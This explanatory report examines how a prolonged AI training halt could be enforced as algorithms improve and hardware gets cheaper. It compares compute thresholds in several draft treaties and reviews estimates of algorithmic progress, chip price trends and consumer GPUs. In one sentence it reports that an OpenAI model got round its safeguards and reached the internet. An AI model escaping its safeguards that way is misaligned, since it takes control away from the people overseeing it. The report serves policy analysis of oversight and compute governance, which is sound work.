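# Enforcing a Long AI Halt as Computing Gets Cheaper and Algorithms Improve

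## What is a prolonged AI halt, and what would have to be enforced?

A prolonged AI halt is an enforced ban, lasting many years or decades, on training AI systems above a set size. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted one. Most of them fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Their drafts differ widely on numbers, but all would limit computing power, because the most capable systems are trained on large clusters of specialised chips, which governments can find and count. Several of the drafters acknowledge that as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a limit that at first constrains a handful of companies would have to constrain many more people.

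### Training, inference and the units of computing

Current AI models are neural networks, each made up of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the network scores well at a task. Developers start with pre-training, in which the network learns general patterns from very large datasets, and continue with post-training, which adapts the network, for example to follow instructions. Inference means running the trained model, such as when a chatbot answers a question.

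Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures how fast a chip or cluster works. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators care about both because the total is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a cluster's speed shows whether its owner could carry out a large training run.

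Speeds are easier to picture in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the speed of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put one H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards catastrophe as the most likely outcome of superintelligence built with present methods. Most consumer PC hardware has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, according to MIRI's *Summary* of their draft.

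A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of cluster, above which the law prohibits an activity or places it under supervision. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half capacity would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. At the same rate per chip, 10^27 FLOP would take the 16 H100s about 2,000 years and a data centre with 100,000 H100s about four months.

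### Why the limits fall on chips

Limiting dangerous abilities would be more direct than limiting training compute, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer it. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing after training comes late, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests miss the dangers nobody thought to test for. Training compute is a crude stand-in for ability, but a regulator can estimate it before training starts.

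Chips are also easier to control than software because they are physical goods. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC needs machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips use. Frontier training takes thousands of these chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, though small facilities are easier to hide.

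Koopmanschap and Barten, in a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must ensure that chips in monitored facilities are not used for anything forbidden, track every new chip from the factory into such a facility, and find any capacity that owners have hidden. The analysis covers only AI accelerators and excludes consumer graphics cards, which makes sense as long as consumer machines are too weak to matter.

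### The proposals and their limits

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data for review, use only techniques from an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities. A cluster means chips that share a site, are connected by links faster than 25 Gbit/s or work together over a network. The speed threshold is 25 Gbit/s because ordinary internet connections are slower. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving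 cars. It would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to cyber or military operations.

Two other drafts set the ban a thousand times higher. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, combines a ban at 10^27 FLOP with licences from 10^25. ControlAI, Miotti's organisation, also wants training licences to be compulsory from 10^25. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for hard caps on both training and running AI. His figures are in the *Appendixes*, and the table lists them with the others, drawing partly on a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

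| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence, registration or monitoring from | Limits on clusters and speed | Meant to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | Potentially decades |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No separate figure | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | Temporary |
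| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition at 10^19 FLOP/s, licence from 10^17 | 20 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on running AI; extra checks on clusters of 10^18 | Until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap, who helped write that proposal, and Barten list it as an outright prohibition. Aguirre counts compute more broadly than others do. He adds a larger model's training compute to that of any small model trained on its output, and a base model's to that of any fine-tuned version. This makes his cap somewhat tighter than it looks, though not nearly a thousand times tighter.

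The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP reflects a disagreement about where to stop. By 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so a ban at 10^27 would let developers keep building at that scale under licence. The MIRI limit was below the frontier even when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake. They also want a buffer against better algorithms. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap existing warships.

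The separate limit on post-training covers existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. No treaty could stop people from running those copies, but one might stop them from making large improvements, so the draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes similar thresholds, with a moratorium starting at 10^24 FLOP and regulation at 10^21.

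The MIRI plan would let existing chips keep running existing models, and it concedes a drawback. A state that decided to break the agreement would already have the hardware and might move quickly, whereas dismantling the chips and the factories could put it a decade or more from its goal. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a middle course, which two of them describe in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make chips that are practical only for inference. That pause would last about ten years. The plan that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors put forward in July 2026 is a slowdown rather than a halt. It would let superintelligence arrive, but over "maybe a decade or so", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

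### How long, and with whose consent

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had been succeeding for years, and once strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project were in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. Nobody can predict when the research will succeed, so the halt has no planned end, only a review conference every three years and a right to withdraw on twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt may not hold for as long as necessary, because leaders could come to fear a rival's secret project more than they fear building superintelligence themselves.

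No state had bound itself to any such halt by early December 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote in the July conference version of their report that the political will does not exist, and Nautilus reported in November that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The permanent ban on superintelligence that Barrett (2026) described in September, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, is only a bill. The companies' measures were voluntary and partial. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing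 human control?* Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued meanwhile, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only legislation could make everyone comply, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### The access effect

If the world found the political will to adopt one of these limits, it would still have to enforce that limit as hardware and algorithms improved. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models these improvements in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* = H(*i*) operations, where H is the price-performance of hardware. That budget yields a model with performance *p* = A(*b*), where A is algorithmic efficiency, so *p* = A(H(*i*)). As H and A improve over time, the same investment yields higher performance.

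Cheaper computing and better algorithms have two effects. Reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys a better model each year. In an open market, small actors gain abilities that only the largest developers had before, while the largest developers advance further. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at a few large developers, which get some time to warn others and build defences before the same abilities spread.

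A halt upsets this order because a cap on training compute limits even the largest investors, however much money they have. Better hardware no longer lets them do bigger training runs, but it still helps smaller developers, who become able to afford the largest run permitted. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in tasks with a natural performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leaders have little left to gain and smaller actors catch up. Under a halt the ceiling would be a legal one, and the leaders' head start would shrink over the years. The hope of developing defences in time depends on that head start.

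Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, while cheaper hardware lets more people afford that compute. Suppose some dangerous ability requires 10^26 FLOP on the day the halt begins. If algorithms improve a hundredfold, it requires 10^24 FLOP, and under the MIRI rules inspectors would still have to approve the run. After another hundredfold improvement it requires 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s could perform in a week, so the unchanged threshold no longer protects anyone. If the price of computing also falls tenfold, that $500,000 cluster costs $50,000, and many more people could own one. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required for a given ability falls threefold each year, and they expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if nothing interrupts the trend. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well.

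Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are difficult engineering and require talented researchers, so cheap computing alone does not give anyone a powerful model. The access effect hardly matters for abilities that published models already have, because releasing a model's weights can't be undone. A halt can still restrict abilities beyond those of the best published models, and enforcement has to keep doing so as the cost of reaching them falls. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, gives the bleakest estimate, that within a few years the resources for building superintelligence could be too small to monitor, and that terrorist groups might eventually obtain them. Whether that is right depends on how many years it takes a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^22.

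## How fast does the computing needed for a given AI capability fall?

Going from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP is a 10,000-fold reduction. That takes a little over eight years if the compute required drops threefold every year, and a little over two years if it drops sixtyfold. Researchers have published estimates at both ends of this range, partly because they measured different things and partly because the data are poor.

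### Measuring the fall

Suppose that reaching some fixed capability takes *F*(0) FLOP of training today. After *t* years of better methods it takes

*F*(*t*) = *F*(0) / *a*^*t*

where *a* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. It halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *a* months, or about every seven and a half months when *a* is 3. The formula treats *a* as constant over time and equal for small and large training runs, and both assumptions may be wrong.

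This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, which is a little misleading because *a* also includes gains from better training data. Anson Ho prefers "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho describes two ways to estimate it. Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Others fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, relating capability to compute and release date. Both methods require each model's release date, training compute and score on a test that stays useful for years. But companies often keep the compute figure secret, and most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a year or two.

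### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They started from a known scaling law that links the loss *L* to the number of weights *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

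*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let each weight and each word of text count for more each year, and fitted the growth rate to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

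Their figure covers pre-training only. It also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which Ho now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. When Ho recalculated the interval with newer data, it ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind replaced next-word prediction with scores on 38 benchmarks. They placed 179 models and all the benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

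capability = *k* × ln *F* + *q*

where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys, and *q* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If *q* rises by Δ*q* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δ*q*/*k*) times less compute. To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in four sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models *q* rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

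Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the team could not explain the large gap. Their full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when they used only the models with the best *q* at each date, whether or not those were the most capable.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. Aaron Scher, who wrote it, also helped write MIRI's draft treaty. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and measured capability with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each capability level, spaced five points apart on the index, Scher fitted a trend line to the models that reached it with record-low compute. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more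 weight to the levels with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

The individual lines fall between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year. The highest figure is partly due to xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute to become the first model in the data to reach its level. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less, but AI training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Even without Grok 3, the line for that level falls about 3,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had made up for weaker methods with more compute. Scher recalculated without them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16. Shah accepted that the objection was wrong but still preferred the median. Shah also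 thinks benchmark scores exaggerate the fall, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on them.

Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction.

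| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, next-word prediction | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, on updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models on 38 benchmarks, mostly pre-training | About 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold; Scher's overall view is 20 | 2 to 200 |
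| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, including post-training | About 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges overlap too much to justify much confidence in any single figure. Still, Scher and Shah agree that threefold is too low for developers matching an existing model, and Ho's more recent guess is also well above the 2024 estimate.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Scher distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress, which are often conflated. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the models that need less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing what developers in 2012 could have built with far more compute than they had.

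Catching up is probably faster, because followers know the result is possible and can often read about the methods. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. As is usual in such counts, the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so the measured fall partly reflects compute that someone else has already used. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them because developers who are catching up will normally use whatever models already exist. Distillation also lowers running costs, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in those costs to it.

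Both rates matter under a halt, but for different abilities. The best models from before the halt would still exist, and anyone with access could use them to train new ones, so the computing smaller developers need to match them could fall at roughly the catch-up rate. The estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold therefore apply if governments want to keep the abilities of today's closed models away from criminals.

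Halts are mainly meant to prevent abilities that no model yet has, so developers cannot get those abilities by distilling an existing model. As Ho points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for a known capability but does not let a developer reach a higher one with the same compute. To surpass the best earlier models while staying under the cap, a developer would need frontier progress, which the 3-fold and 6-fold estimates come closer to measuring. This slower rate would apply only while the halt held. If one violator secretly trained a stronger model and its outputs or weights leaked, everyone else could start catching up with it.

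### Sudden jumps and the cost of repeating GPT-2

Some improvements arrive all at once rather than at a steady yearly rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer, a 2017 neural network design now used in almost all language models, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is nearly two years of progress at their average rate. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, though these models cost more to run. A regulator who allowed only for the average rate could therefore lose nearly two years of safety margin when a single paper came out.

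Better data may have reduced the compute needed even more than better designs have. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from unselected web pages, with the newer Qwen3, whose developers trained it on huge amounts of artificial mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does better on benchmarks partly because its training resembled them. It may be worse than Llama 2 at untested tasks, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, the compute needed for an untested ability has fallen more slowly than the estimates suggest. This offers limited reassurance, because someone who wanted a particular dangerous ability could choose training data to suit it.

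*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) checks the trend by experiment. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. The 2019 combination paired the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year, with a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which is close to what GPT-2 learned from. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2025 combination needed 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the score that the 2019 combination reached with 10^19 FLOP, or about a fifteenth as much.

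That is a fall of only 1.57-fold a year, which Patel and Han note is well below the usual threefold. Newer data alone cut the computing needed 12-fold over the six years and newer designs alone cut it 3.7-fold, but together they cut it by less than the product of the two. Patel and Han attribute the slower fall partly to their runs being too small to show many of the gains, and they think many design improvements helped mainly by making much larger runs possible. They also warn that most of the datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, so the gains from better selection will eventually run out.

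Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate in a 2020 experiment with image recognition. Matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year. Both experiments held the task fixed and retrained models from scratch, and both gave lower rates than the surveys of published models.

### Does the gain depend on the size of the run?

The low rates at small scale may have a common cause. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that results if the compute needed halves about every eight months for about a decade. They trained small transformers, removed the improvements researchers had made since 2017, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. They also trained LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. The LSTM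 needed only 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. The total gain was still below 100-fold after they added published estimates for improvements they could not test.

They then trained both types at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers cut the computing needed 352-fold and that all the improvements together cut it 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Developers with little compute gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP the total may have been only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

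This is a long extrapolation from small experiments, in which no model had more than 29 million weights. The result is also sensitive to how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. The study did not test the effect of better data and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho finds the argument plausible but does not think it explains everything, because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

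If gains depend on scale, very small training runs, such as those on a home computer, are less of a worry than the average rates suggest. This is less reassuring for the limits in the MIRI draft, because 10^22 FLOP is about the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues project gains in the thousands. A cap would, however, stop developers from getting more out of old ideas by using them in larger runs. Further falls in the compute needed for a given capability would have to come from new ideas or better data, and finding those ideas may take a lot of compute. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that developing and testing the biggest past advances had required large amounts of compute.

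Because compute has diminishing returns, a cap on it holds capability back by less than its size suggests. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that each increase in compute improves next-word prediction by less than the one before. Models with small budgets should therefore approach the best ones, and even a company that scales up exponentially faster than its rivals should end up with little advantage. In the formula of Ho, Denain and colleagues, diminishing returns mean a smaller *k*, which makes exp(Δ*q*/*k*) larger, so a modest improvement in methods can replace a great deal of compute.

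The argument depends on whether next-word prediction is a good guide to the abilities people care about. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson defend the link with benchmark data, but a small difference in prediction could still separate a model that can do a dangerous task from one that cannot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends their analysis to the compute used to run a model and finds sharply diminishing returns there too, including on a measure of the longest task a model can complete. A developer under a training cap could therefore make up for only some of the missing training by letting a model think for longer.

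### How far could the requirement fall?

None of these estimates shows where the fall would end. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They warn that their results are not compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one, now or in the future. A rate estimated from two or even eleven years of data is a weak guide to how far the computing needed would fall during a halt lasting decades.

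The human brain is one basis for estimating how far the computing needed to train human-level AI could fall. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) takes Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computing the brain does and infers that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100, would do that much computing in about 30 years. Barnett put the price of this compute at around $1 million in 2023. He also sees little reason why training could not become cheaper still, because evolution did not shape the brain to be cheap to produce in a modern economy.

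The inference has several weaknesses. Nobody can measure the brain's computing rate directly, and if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the total. The calculation also covers only what one person learns in a lifetime. A baby is born with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and AI developers would have to find some substitute for that head start. None of the models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 could match people at everything. Developers lack a learning method as efficient as the brain's. Such a method exists, because the brain uses one, but that is no guide to how long it would take to discover.

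Developers could get below Barnett's 10^24 FLOP by training on the outputs of stronger models, or by building systems that are dangerous at one task and poor at most others. Superintelligence might take much more, though. Still, Barnett's figure is the same as the MIRI limit. If he is right, even the strictest of the proposals would eventually depend on inspectors to recognise a human-level training run among those they are asked to approve.

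## How fast does the hardware get cheaper?

Barnett's price of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP dates from 2023, and it changes with price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Price-performance has improved by about 50% a year since 2023 for data-centre chips. It improved more slowly for consumer graphics cards, and in 2026 it fell because memory became scarce.

### Data-centre chips

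The most recent measurement comes from Epoch AI. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers added up the speed of the AI chips that manufacturers sold and divided the total by what the chips cost:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Otherwise, a chip would seem faster whenever it used shorter, less precise numbers. In constant 2025 dollars, speed per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which doubles speed per dollar about every 1.7 years. That is faster than the earlier Epoch AI figure in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024).

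Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's own price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so buyers gained by switching to newer chips rather than waiting for old ones to get cheaper. Newer chips also brought the longer-term gains. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times faster. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, which over nine years also works out at 49% a year.

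These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads run slower. The prices cover the chips but not the servers around them. Epoch AI also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the two companies pay to have them made, a price no outside buyer could get. Regulation affects the figures too. Nvidia weakened the H20 to satisfy American export rules for China, and in 2024 it offered about a third of the H100's speed per dollar, a gap equal to two to three years of progress at the average rate.

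### Gaming cards and the memory shortage

Epoch AI's series leaves out gaming cards, but Nvidia's specifications and launch prices for its top models give a rough trend. The RTX 3090 of 2020 reached 142 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and cost $1,499. The RTX 4090 of 2022 reached 330 trillion for $1,599, and the RTX 5090 of January 2025 reached 419 trillion for $1,999. Speed per dollar more than doubled between the 3090 and the 4090, then rose by only about 1% with the 5090. Over the whole period it improved by about 20% a year before adjusting for inflation. Three cards are too few for a meaningful confidence interval, but the improvement looks much slower than for data-centre chips.

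Then prices jumped. Manufacturers make the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips on the same production lines as the ordinary memory in PCs and graphics cards. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, high-bandwidth memory sells for about 30% more, so the three companies that make roughly 90% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, have shifted production towards it. JP Morgan expected DRAM prices to rise by 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. TrendForce's *NVIDIA, AMD Reportedly Plan Price Hikes Starting 1Q26* (2026) reports that the price of graphics card memory rose by several hundred percent within months.

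Card makers passed the cost on to buyers. In Germany the average price of Nvidia's RTX 50 series rose 66% between November 2025 and October 2026, according to *За год видеокарты Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 подорожали в Европе* (2026), which uses shop prices tracked by the website 3DCenter. Prices rose fastest for cards with 16 GB of memory or more. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the rise at 35% in three months. By October, cards in ten countries cost on average 44% more than at launch, and the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost $9,400, up from $6,890 a month earlier, according to UNIAN's *Геймери залишаться без ПК*. The RTX 5090 may be so expensive partly because Nvidia is using the same silicon for professional AI cards, though TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* treats this as a rumour.

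At $9,400, the top card, an RTX 5090, gives less than half as much speed per dollar as an RTX 3090 did at launch in 2020, despite six years of improvement in the technology. Buyers of cheaper cards lost much less, perhaps a year of progress at the rate data-centre hardware improves.

It is harder to tell whether data-centre buyers also lost ground, because Epoch AI's price series ends just as the shortage begins. Developers who rent chips by the hour probably lost ground too. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which would tend to push rents up.

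The shortage could last for years. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply even in 2030. But both forecasts depend on AI companies continuing to buy. Data centres were on course to use about 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026, so a halt that cut their orders could end the shortage and make home computing cheaper again.

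### An RTX 5090 beside an H100

The table compares the two chips, mostly from Nvidia's specifications.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 419 trillion FLOP/s | 990 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Speed of reading from memory | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Link to other chips, each way | About 64 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Price | $1,999 at launch, $9,400 in October 2026 | About $26,000 in 2025 |

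MIRI's statement that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware is about right for gaming PCs. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 is 3 times as fast as an RTX 4090, 4.4 times as fast as an RTX 5080, 8 times as fast as an RTX 5070 and slightly over 10 times as fast as an RTX 5060 Ti. However, it is only 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090, and much more than 10 times as fast as an office laptop without a separate graphics card.

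At the launch price, matching the speed of one H100 took about $4,700 worth of RTX 5090 gaming cards. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, a January 2026 paper, still compared $2,000 for the card with more than $25,000 for an H100. At October's price, matching an H100's speed cost about $22,000, so most of the gaming card's price advantage on speed had gone.

However, AI work is often limited by how fast a chip can read memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. An ordinary language model has to read all of its weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 40 billion weights, compressed to about 4 bits each, occupies 22 GB. An RTX 5090 could do the arithmetic for about 5,000 tokens a second, but it can read 22 GB only about 80 times a second. For a single user, the card therefore produces at most about 80 tokens a second, and its processors are idle most of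 the time.

A model of that size is also about the largest that fits. Epoch AI calculates that, besides the weights, the card's 32 GB must hold about 7 GB of notes on the conversation so far and about 2 GB for other software. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so their notes can grow to about 15 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Standard methods store each weight at higher precision, along with the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections, using about 16 bytes per weight. The 40-billion-weight model would need about 640 GB, the combined memory of 20 RTX 5090s, plus more for intermediate results.

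Those 20 cards would have to work together, and the links between them are their weakest point. Nvidia dropped its fast chip-to-chip link from gaming cards after the RTX 3090. In a simple training scheme for this model, each machine sends the others about 80 GB of corrections after every step. That takes about 0.2 seconds over an H100's link, 1.3 seconds over an RTX 5090's connection to its PC, and 26 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, the link speed in MIRI's definition of a cluster. Over a 1 Gbit/s home connection it takes almost 11 minutes, so the transfers alone would take two years over 100,000 training steps.

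This is why MIRI's draft would let inspectors restrict the speed of links in monitored data centres as well as the number of chips, and why it lists decentralised training as restricted research. Methods that send corrections less often, or compress them, would make scattered gaming cards more useful for training even if the cards did not improve.

### When frontier models reach home computers

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes before a single top gaming card can run a model as good as the world's best. It compared the leading models that fit on such a card with the leading models of any size. The small models were 7.4 months behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 7.3 months behind on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. They were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the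 better of two answers. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from LG, scored 74% the following July.

The real lag may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months, because Epoch AI warns that developers tend to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the lag was longest on the measure that depends on users' preferences. On LM Arena, though, the small models were improving faster than the frontier models, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

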